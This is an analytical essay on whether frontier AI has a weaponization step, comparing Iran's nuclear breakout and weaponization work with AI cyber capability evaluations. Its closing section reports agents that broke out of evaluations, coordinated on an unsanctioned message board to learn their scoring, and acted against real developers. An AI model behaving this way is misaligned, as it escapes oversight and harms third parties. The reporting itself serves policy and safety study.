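# Does Frontier AI Have a Weaponization Step Between Civilian Capability and Military Use?

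## What separates enriched uranium from a usable nuclear weapon?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Companies build these models mainly for civilian customers, who use them to write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. Armed forces have uses for the same abilities. Governments have faced a similar overlap in nuclear energy, where a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make the material for bombs. Turning that material into a weapon takes a state further work and time, and other governments can look for signs of it. It is hard to judge whether frontier AI has a comparable stage between the civilian product and the military use without knowing what the nuclear stage consists of and how long it lasts.

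### Latency and the material

Latency is the specialist term for a state's capacity to build a nuclear weapon it has not built. States acquire it largely through dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The nonproliferation scholar Christopher Hobbs explains that fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) is the main hurdle to building a bomb, but power reactors also run on it, and ballistic missiles also carry conventional warheads. A government can therefore assemble much of what it needs for a weapon under a civil programme. A threshold state is one that could build a weapon soon after deciding to but has not made that decision. Iran is the most closely studied recent case. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) concludes that Iran's threshold capability failed to deter major Israeli and American attacks.

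Iran's route to a nuclear weapon involves enriching uranium. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, but reactors and bombs depend on the much rarer uranium-235. Gas centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride at high speed to raise the share of uranium-235. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), last updated in October, gives the usual levels as below 5 percent for power reactors, 20 percent for some research reactors and about 90 percent for weapons.

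Iran has enriched uranium to 60 percent, which is most of the way to 90 percent because the early stages of enrichment take most of the effort, as Matthew Wald points out in the *Breakthrough Journal*. Natural uranium has roughly 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That ratio falls to 19 to 1 at 5 percent enrichment, less than 1 to 1 at 60 percent, and about 1 to 9 at 90 percent. A plant that has reached 60 percent has already removed more than 99 percent of the uranium-238.

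The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, estimates that Iran has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That is enough for nine or ten weapons after further enrichment, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

Breakout time is the time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS written soon after the June 2025 strikes on Iran, puts that amount at roughly 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Breakout time doesn't include the time needed to turn the material into a weapon, so a state can have a breakout time of a week and still be many months from having one.

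### The work that remains

This later work is called weaponization. More generally, a weaponization step is work with no civilian purpose that turns a civilian capability into a usable weapon.

Centrifuges produce enriched uranium as a gas, but a bomb needs solid metal. Technicians must first convert the gas to metal, then cast and machine it into the parts of a core. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* notes that the metal is a threat only if the state has already perfected the other parts, such as the explosives and the firing circuit, and made sure that they work together.

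Those other parts belong to a design, which in Iran's case was an implosion device. In this design, a shell of chemical explosive surrounds the nuclear material and compresses it, quickly and evenly, until a chain reaction can sustain itself. Even compression is difficult because an ordinary detonator sets off an explosion that spreads outward from a point, while an implosion needs a smooth wave converging on the centre. The designers therefore need very fast detonators that fire together and a further system that reshapes the wave. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes what the agency had learned of Iran's work on both problems. Iran told inspectors that it had fired two or three detonators within about a microsecond of each other. A member state reported that Iran had also tested a hemispherical explosive charge in 2003, recording the result with optical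 fibres and a high-speed camera.

Engineers must then test whether the design works. They can do this without a nuclear explosion by replacing the uranium with another metal and observing how the explosives compress it. According to information given to the IAEA, Iran made such simulated components from dense materials such as tungsten.

The last step is delivery. A first device might travel by truck or ship, but a missile warhead has to fit in the missile's nose and still work after the flight. The IAEA examined documents describing studies on refitting the payload chamber of Iran's Shahab-3 missile for a new payload.

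Iranian officials halted the organised programme in late 2003, before it was finished. The Congressional Research Service reports that the IAEA has indicated Iran still lacks a viable weapon design and a suitable detonation system. Iran may also have too little experience making uranium metal.

### Adding up the time

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and the major powers limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of uranium so that making the material for one weapon would take at least a year. US intelligence agencies judged at the time that the remaining steps, known as weaponization, would also take about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran needed "probably less than one week" to make the material. The weaponization estimate had hardly changed by April 2022,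 when a State Department official put it at approximately one year.

How much closer the faster enrichment brought Iran to a bomb depends on whether enrichment and weaponization overlap. Making the material takes time E, and weaponizing it takes time W. If a state does both at once, the total is the longer of the two, max(E, W). If it finishes one before starting the other, the total is E + W.

| Making the material (E) | Weaponization (W) | Total in parallel | Total in series |
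|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years |
| 1 week | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year and 1 week |
| 1 week | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months and 1 week |
| 1 week | none | 1 week | 1 week |

US intelligence agencies assumed that Iran could enrich uranium and work on weaponization at the same time. On that assumption, cutting enrichment from a year to a week saves no time, because weaponization still takes a year. If Iran had to finish enrichment first, the same cut would save 51 weeks. Either way, faster enrichment cannot bring the total below the roughly one year that weaponization takes. The time to a weapon equals the time to the material only in the last row, where there is no weaponization step.

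Real programmes fall between the two cases. David Albright notes in *Going for the Bomb*, written before the 2025 strikes, that the tasks can run in parallel but final assembly has to wait for the weapons-grade uranium. Designers can perfect explosives with substitute metals in the meantime, but the last of the metalwork has to wait too. The total time is therefore closer to the longer of enrichment and preparatory weapons work, plus a short period for final metalwork and assembly.

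Either producing the material or building the weapon can take longer, and this can change over time. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* recounts that when Iran stopped its programme in 2003, its biggest bottleneck was material, and it would have needed at least a few more years to accumulate enough for one weapon. After two decades of building centrifuges, weaponization became the longer task. Iran might even skip the last round of enrichment, since Iran Watch observes that a state can make weapons directly from 60 percent enriched uranium. All the remaining time would then be spent on weaponization.

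The one-year figure for weaponization is also the longest of the recent estimates for a first device. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, put it at "several months" when he testified to Congress in March 2023, without explaining his assumptions. Albright estimates six months or less for a crude first weapon and about two years for a revived production programme that makes missile warheads. The widest gap is between US and Israeli estimates. CSIS reports that before the June 2025 strikes, US intelligence allowed at least three months for assembling a deliverable weapon, while Israel's Mossad thought Iran could have a crude device in 15 days. The two services shared much of their intelligence, but their estimates differed because Israeli analysts were timing a rudimentary device and American analysts were timing a weapon Iran could launch.

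Reuters' more recent *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reports US agencies' estimates of the total time Iran would need to produce the material and build a bomb. Before June 2025, the estimate was three to six months. It rose to nine months to a year after the strikes that month, and the war that began in February 2026 had not changed it by May. Producing the material accounted for only about a week of the earlier estimate, which implies that the agencies had already lowered their estimate for weaponization to well below a year.

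The source of the extra months is less clear. The June strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. CSIS estimated afterwards that making material for one weapon might take one to three months if Iran could still reach its stockpile, and at least six to twelve if it could not. With one to three months of enrichment and three to six months of weaponization, the total would stay at three to six months if Iran did both at once and rise to four to nine if it did one after the other. A total of nine to twelve months suggests that US analysts either doubted Iran's access to the stockpile or thought the strikes had also set back the weapons work. Officials have not published the breakdown, and the Congressional Research Service describes the current assessed timeline as unclear.

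### Warning, evidence and a decision

These months are valuable to other states because they allow time to act. Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, wrote that negotiators chose the one-year breakout goal to leave time "to generate an international response", a remark included in the April 2026 version of the Congressional Research Service brief.

Warning time is shorter than total time, however, because it starts only when somebody notices. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Response to Bulletin Iran article* estimated that inspectors would notice within a few weeks at worst, and perhaps on the same day, if uranium were moved out of inspected stores. Explosives work in an undeclared building is much easier to hide. Albright describes how a government could exploit this by working secretly on the weapon for the first four months of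 a six-month programme and only then diverting the uranium. If nobody had found the weapons work, Western governments might have less than two months to respond, whereas they would have most of the six months if the uranium were diverted first. No inspector has visited the attacked sites since June 2025, and in November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026), so for now the warning depends largely on intelligence agencies.

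Weaponization also leaves traces that a civil programme cannot easily explain, though fewer than one might expect. The IAEA's 2011 report on Iran listed some activities that had both civilian and military applications and others that were specific to nuclear weapons. The fast detonators had a few non-nuclear uses, and Iran said it had developed them for civil and conventional military purposes. A foreign expert who lectured in Iran on the physics of explosions was ostensibly there to help make industrial diamonds. The case was persuasive because the pieces fitted together. For instance, the explosive system in the 2003 test matched the dimensions of the payload that other documents assigned to the missile. The IAEA also learned that, after the halt order, staff cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces so that little would remain to identify the work.

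People can disagree about what even good evidence shows. In 2024 and early 2025, American and Israeli agencies saw signs that Iran was doing new computer modelling and explosive tests, but US intelligence still judged that it was not building a weapon. Israel bombed a suspected test site at Parchin in October 2024.

Starting weaponization is also a political decision. A government can describe enrichment as energy policy for decades without committing itself to a bomb, but someone has to order the weapon. *US and Israel said Iran’s nuclear weapons research was a reason* (2026), an interview republished by the British defence institute RUSI, treats that decision as more important than the material. US intelligence agencies watched for such an order, and in 2025 they reported that Iran's supreme leader had not reauthorized the weapons programme suspended in 2003. His successor, Mojtaba Khamenei,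 is more interested in nuclear weapons, according to US assessments described in Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). He is also thought to prefer a missile warhead to a crude device, although the warhead would take longer. Much of that intelligence dates from before the war.

### What breakout time misses

In public debate, people often confuse breakout time with time to a weapon. In February 2026 the US envoy Steve Witkoff described Iran as a week away, and an arms-control analyst told PolitiFact that any precise breakout timeline was "murky and highly assumption-based".

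The Congressional Research Service expressed a more basic reservation in its April 2026 brief, which stated that the breakout concept "does not accurately measure" Iran's nuclear weapons capability. The October update softened this, calling the concept an incomplete measure. The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use the plants it had declared to inspectors. The US government had long thought a covert plant more likely, although neither it nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of one. The estimate was most useful as a bargaining tool, because it let negotiators express limits on centrifuges and stockpiles as a single figure. It also helped officials win support for the agreement at home. It covered only the steps that inspectors could measure, which did not include weaponization.

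### The corresponding terms in AI

If enriched uranium has an AI counterpart, it is a trained model. To train a model, a developer runs it on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its output. The weights hold what the model has learned, and they fit in files that people can copy. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

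Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers can send requests and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and the developer then has no practical way to recall the copies.

Before release, developers usually add safety training, which makes a model refuse harmful requests, such as for help attacking a computer network. In AI, "safeguards" means all the measures a developer uses against misuse, including safety training, filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access. In nuclear policy, the word refers to the IAEA's inspections and its accounting of nuclear material.

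The developer of an open-weight model pays the large expense of training it before release. A military that downloads the model avoids that expense, but it still needs inference compute, which is the computing power used to run a trained model. The amount needed grows with use. Thousands of copies running continuously need far more than one copy answering occasional questions.

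## What would count as a weaponization step for AI?

A military that has a frontier model and the compute to run it may still have work to do before the model is useful in war. Engineers might have to retrain it, and security officials might have to approve it. Some of this work could resemble building a nuclear weapon, and some could resemble what any company does with new software. Telling the two apart requires a definition of AI weaponization that doesn't assume the answer.

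### A definition based on effects

Writers on AI policy often use "weaponization" without defining it. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes a definition as part of a wider criticism of US policy, which it argues has judged danger by the computing power used in training.

Gupta and Reddie recognize two routes to weaponization. Someone can deliberately use an AI system to produce certain effects, or the system can have an "objective immediate capability" to produce them, whatever its developer intended. The effects include physical, digital and psychological harm, as well as "an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which they explain as letting a smaller force neutralize a larger one. A system also qualifies if it materially facilitates any of these effects by reducing the skill, time or resources an attacker needs.

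Intent separates a terrorist from a toxicologist who uses the same software. But intent is hard to prove, and Gupta and Reddie consider it an insufficient basis for prevention, so they added the capability route, under which a system counts as weaponized "by virtue of its performance". Their examples are a system that can design new pathogens and one that can generate zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about.

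Almost any capable system might help an attacker after enough further work, so the definition needs a boundary. Gupta and Reddie require the harm to be immediate or "achievable with low-resource modifications". They give the example of a crop-monitoring model that could identify military targets only after substantial retraining or a change to its architecture. They accept that it has latent military potential but don't count it as weaponized.

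### Weapons by performance alone

A frontier model that can generate zero-day exploits meets this definition as soon as its training ends, when no military has obtained it and perhaps only the developer knows what it can do. Because the model already counts as a weapon, no later step can count as weaponization. The definition therefore rules out a weaponization step for AI, whatever a military must still do to use the model.

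The boundary is more useful than the performance rule because it depends on how much work remains, which evidence can settle. Uranium enriched to 90 percent still needs months of work on metal and explosives, which is more than a low-resource modification, so a similar boundary would not class it as a weapon. The performance rule considers only the model, but a military may also need the developer's consent, a secure place to run the model or a way into the target's network.

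The clause on facilitation is also very broad. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose AI systems can already give detailed instructions for obtaining and constructing pathogens and toxins. The report cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since surpassed, outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. If such help materially reduces the skill an attacker needs, most frontier models count as weaponized under this clause, including those that have only helped legitimate biologists.

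Gupta and Reddie propose testing whether a model can design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to synthesize one. They would require more than knowledge because a model can describe a nerve agent without being able to do either. This narrows the clause, but they don't specify how much help is material or how many hours of retraining are substantial.

Their definition makes more sense for its intended purpose. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release or an export has to act before anyone misuses the model, and so has reason to prefer a definition that applies early. The definition works poorly for measuring the time between a model's release and its military use, because the measured period can start and end at the same moment.

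The legal basis Gupta and Reddie give for the definition suggests a narrower one. Under international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, the assessment of a weapon depends more on its effects and use than on its physical form. States must review whether the law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, and Gupta and Reddie note that these reviews consider foreseeable use and operational context. They write that an AI model is "not a weapon by virtue of its architecture" but can become one through intentional development, modification or deployment for military effect. This implies that a model is not a weapon at first, but the performance rule treats the most capable models as weapons from the start.

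Definitions of autonomous weapons usually apply to a complete system. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that no definition is universally accepted, but the most commonly cited one, from the US Department of Defense, covers systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A language model on a server cannot do that until somebody connects it to sensors and a weapon. The definition's weakness is that it hardly applies to a model that drafts a campaign plan or breaks into a computer network.

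### Distinguishability and integration

A weaponization step matters to other governments partly because they may be able to see it. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed a theory of why states have managed to limit some military technologies and not others, based on two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

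States need closer inspections to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widespread, those inspections are dangerous because they expose other secrets to the inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Warships, aircraft |
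| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

Distinguishability can be judged by four attributes of a technology: its physical characteristics, how people develop it, how they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use. Rockets show how changes in design and deployment can make civilian and military versions easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space programme and its nuclear missiles. The United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964 and wanted to inspect both space and missile sites, but the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on well-known launch pads above ground. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections. Military planners had chosen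 silos to help the missiles survive an attack, and the visible difference was a side effect.

Military uses of biotechnology have remained hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Some lethal agents are microscopic and have several peaceful uses, and the civilian industry serves many parts of the economy. States agreed to ban biological weapons, but the ban has no verification protocols.

Vaynman and Volpe also rate civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, though people often treat it as the clear case. They argue that the two paths overlap "until the final weaponization stage". States accepted intrusive inspections anyway because nuclear technology is niche, so an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

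Frontier AI scores badly on both dimensions. A file of weights looks the same whoever runs it, and the training that makes a model good at commercial programming also helps it find flaws in an enemy's software. Armed forces and civilian businesses are both adopting it widely. Vaynman and Volpe expected in 2023 that any signs of military purpose would be buried in the code, and that states would refuse to reveal that code. They place AI in the dead zone in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

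Conversion speed is the least certain of the four attributes for AI. The 2025 chapter suggests that AI could cut conversion from months to hours, as developers retrain models for new tasks. Its example, the quick arming of commercial drones in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, concerns hardware and doesn't show how long a military takes to convert a model. The historical cases are also an imperfect guide, because Vaynman and Volpe exclude technologies that only enhance other weapons, such as electricity, from their set of 24, and they put AI in that class.

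Deployment might yet make military AI easier to recognize, as it helped to do with missiles. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that running military models on isolated networks with distinct hardware could produce signs that monitors can detect. But seeing the hardware isn't enough by itself. A War on the Rocks article on frontier computing points out that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical installation that needs power and cooling, yet the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

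### Four kinds of remaining work

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), a paper from OpenAI, applies Vaynman and Volpe's theory to foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey argues that the models' generality lowers the cost of moving from civilian to military uses, but notes that a military may still have to pay for research on a specific application, testing in military conditions, connection to military hardware and compatibility with existing defence systems. Hickey adds that developers' policies affect who can use a model and for what.

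These requirements fall into four groups according to who has to meet them. Technical alteration is work on the model itself, such as retraining it on military data or removing its safety training. Permission from the developer covers contracts, terms of use and access to restricted models. Fielding covers the approvals, data connections, secure hosting and staff training a military needs to use a model. Physical delivery covers the sensors, vehicles and munitions that turn a model's output into an effect on a target.

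Not every use needs all four. An air force that wants a model to summarize intelligence reports needs fielding but no munitions. If it downloads an open-weight model, it can run the model without waiting for the developer to approve each use, although the licence may still forbid some uses. If it wants the same model to guide a missile, it needs a missile and probably a lot of engineering to connect the two.

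Four tests show how closely each kind of work resembles nuclear weaponization:

- How long does it take? The time runs from a decision to use the model to the point where it can do the military task. Work done in parallel counts once, as it did for Iran.
- What does it cost? Only the extra cost to a military that already has access to the model matters here, so the developer's spending on training is left out.
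- Can outsiders see it? A developer may see how customers use a model on its servers, while a foreign government sees nothing. Warning requires that rivals, or someone who will tell them, can notice.
- Does it have a civilian explanation? The work is weak evidence of military intent if a company with no military customers would do the same.

Before looking at particular cases, one can say roughly where the answers are likely to come from.

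| Remaining work | Main costs | Who might notice | Civilian counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alteration | Data, engineers, computing for retraining | The developer, if it hosts the model; otherwise perhaps nobody | Companies retrain models for their own tasks |
| Permission | Negotiation, or settling for another model | The developer, and the public if someone announces a contract | Business customers also accept terms of use |
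| Fielding | Secure computing, data links, testing, training | Suppliers, legislators, intelligence agencies | Banks and hospitals also secure and test software |
| Physical delivery | Sensors, vehicles, munitions | Satellites and intelligence agencies, for large equipment | Strong for small drones, weak for warheads |

The tests can give different answers for the same work. Suppose a military needs a year to field a model, which is as long as the highest recent estimate for Iranian weaponization. Rivals could use that year to prepare if they knew about the work. But a bank might take just as long to connect the same model to its records, so the work would reveal little about intent. Fielding would then be a gap between the civilian product and its military use, but not a weaponization step, which requires work with no civilian purpose. Making explosive lenses for an implosion bomb nearly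 meets that condition, but training staff does not.

### The same technology or one component?

Two broad views of military AI lead to opposite expectations about these tests. The stronger view is that civilian and military AI are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts", as Dasdan (2025) puts it in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Dasdan concludes that no one could restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI has no equivalent of the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes. In their example, a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and has no separate "mode" for the harmful use.

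Both works make the line between civilian and military nuclear work look clearer than it is. Klyman and Piliero place it at bomb-grade enrichment and the extraction of plutonium, while Dasdan describes nuclear programmes as partly separable because inspectors can monitor enrichment levels. Yet Iran enriched uranium most of the way to weapons grade under a declared civilian programme. Much of what distinguishes a weapons programme comes later, in the work on explosives and firing systems. The corresponding question for AI is what happens after a capable model exists. Klyman and Piliero observe that retraining can cheaply remove a model's guardrails, but they don't examine how a model is put to military use.

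The opposing view is that a model is only a component of a military capability. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes AI as an enabling technology, unlike landmines and missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that frontier models will augment existing military tools through partnerships between AI companies and defence contractors. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn prefer to govern AI sector by sector, which fits the idea that its effects depend on what people build it into.

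Vaynman and Volpe hold parts of both views. They compare AI to electricity and reject the idea that it is a stand-alone "superweapon", but they also expect conversion to military use to be very fast. These positions are compatible because a component can be quick to install. Enriched uranium is also only a component of a bomb, and for Iran in 2003 it was the part that would have taken longest to get. If an armed force already has the drones, networks and trained staff, a downloaded model may be the only thing it still needs.

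Calling the technology identical doesn't settle whether there is a weaponization step either, because Dasdan's phrase about different deployment contexts doesn't specify how long it takes to move a model between them. A military with old computers and slow approvals could take years. The component view is strongest for a missile, where the model performs one function among many, and weakest for a cyberattack, where the code a model writes may be the weapon itself.

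## Can a cyber-capable model attack as released?

Of all military uses, hacking should need the least work after a frontier model's release. Attacking a computer network consists largely of reading, reasoning and writing code, which models already do for commercial customers, and nobody has to build anything physical. The argument that frontier AI has no weaponization step is therefore strongest for hacking, and by late 2026 it could be tested against controlled experiments, accidents and reports of state use.

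### The newest tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests frontier models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results from the hardest range it has built. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for models to find.

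Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details. Its only instruction was to take administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5 percent of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is probably higher.

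The attacks were also quick and cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI found that the models, without being given a plan, formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. In a nuclear programme, engineers face a new set of technical problems once they have the material. On Zero Energy, the model solved the corresponding problems itself, usually in less than a day.

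The models may not have needed special training for this either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, outsiders have no separate stage of development to look for.

OpenAI now places both GPT-6.2 models in "Critical", its top category of cyber risk. It defines a Critical model as one that, without human help, can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. AISI believes its results support the rating, particularly on the ability to carry out a whole attack.

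### What Zero Energy left out

The range had automated defences but no security team watching the network and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore gives no information about whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network. Those abilities matter to a military, which may want to hide in an enemy's network for months and then disrupt it at a chosen moment.

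Unlike most organisations, the simulated company also had no cloud services or real users. AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections because they worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. AISI treats the runs as if an attacker had already gained a foothold, and plans to test breaking in from outside separately.

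Lack of internet access also limited the models, and AISI expects that better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance could improve their results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though a military would probably use them this way first.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The public version of Astra would refuse many of the same requests. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy therefore shows what the model can do after training, but not what any given customer can get it to do.

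### Mythos and the earlier ranges

Eight months before Zero Energy, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and initially gave only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

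These exercises test skills separately, but a real attack joins dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, from the first survey to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

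AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range focused on the systems that run industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was twice as good on The Last Ones. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before.

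| Range | Model | Completed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Small, undefended network; access already granted; no penalty for detection |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Same |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Same |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Hardened network, but no human defenders; easier start than intended |
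| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | Same |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Same |

The lack of a penalty for detection affects what the success rates mean. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 has an 83 percent chance of at least one success in five tries. On a range, failed attempts only use up computing time. On a monitored network, the first failure might alert the defenders, who could then block the next four attempts. A 30 percent success rate, though very useful against an unmonitored target, is therefore much less useful against a monitored one.

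In April, AISI judged that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Results on Zero Energy, a newer range with much better defences, partly answer that question. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, yet it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Zero Energy was evidently much harder, but OpenAI's next generation of models completed it.

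Models are improving at cyber tasks so quickly that it is risky to define a gap by what they cannot yet do, whereas the work of building a nuclear weapon does not shrink at such a rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimates rest on few long tasks, and AISI does not treat them as a forecast.

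### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attack on well-maintained software usually requires a flaw that nobody has fixed. Finding the flaw and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, are separate skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on both.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in the ability to exploit flaws was real.

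Its evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits through Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos to secure important software, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several other AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI suspects that earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

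That suspicion doesn't weaken the case for "no gap", because if older and cheaper models could already find flaws, attackers had part of the capability before Mythos arrived. Exploit writing, the skill in which Epoch AI found the clearest improvement, is also the part of hacking that most resembles making a weapon, because an attacker can't use a flaw without code that exploits it.

Newer evidence suggests that models have since improved at both. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave the model 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that the older model had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. One exploit worked only because the testers had turned off a layer of browser protection, so it would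 not have given an attacker full control of an ordinary browser.

Irregular also found that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52 percent on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent, while its scores on attacking networks and exploiting flaws rose to 100 percent. The set has only 22 tasks, but the results fit the main uncertainty about Zero Energy. Models have become much better at getting into systems, but there is little public evidence that they have become better at staying unnoticed.

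### When models reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI says Astra took no part, so the break-in didn't depend on the models that later solved Zero Energy.

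AISI had its own incident that summer, described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had given agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools, and some of them acted against real people outside the test. OpenAI reports 19 such events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the role of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. One developer rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its controls, and announced on 1 October that it could resume most of them.

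Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during evaluations over the summer, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

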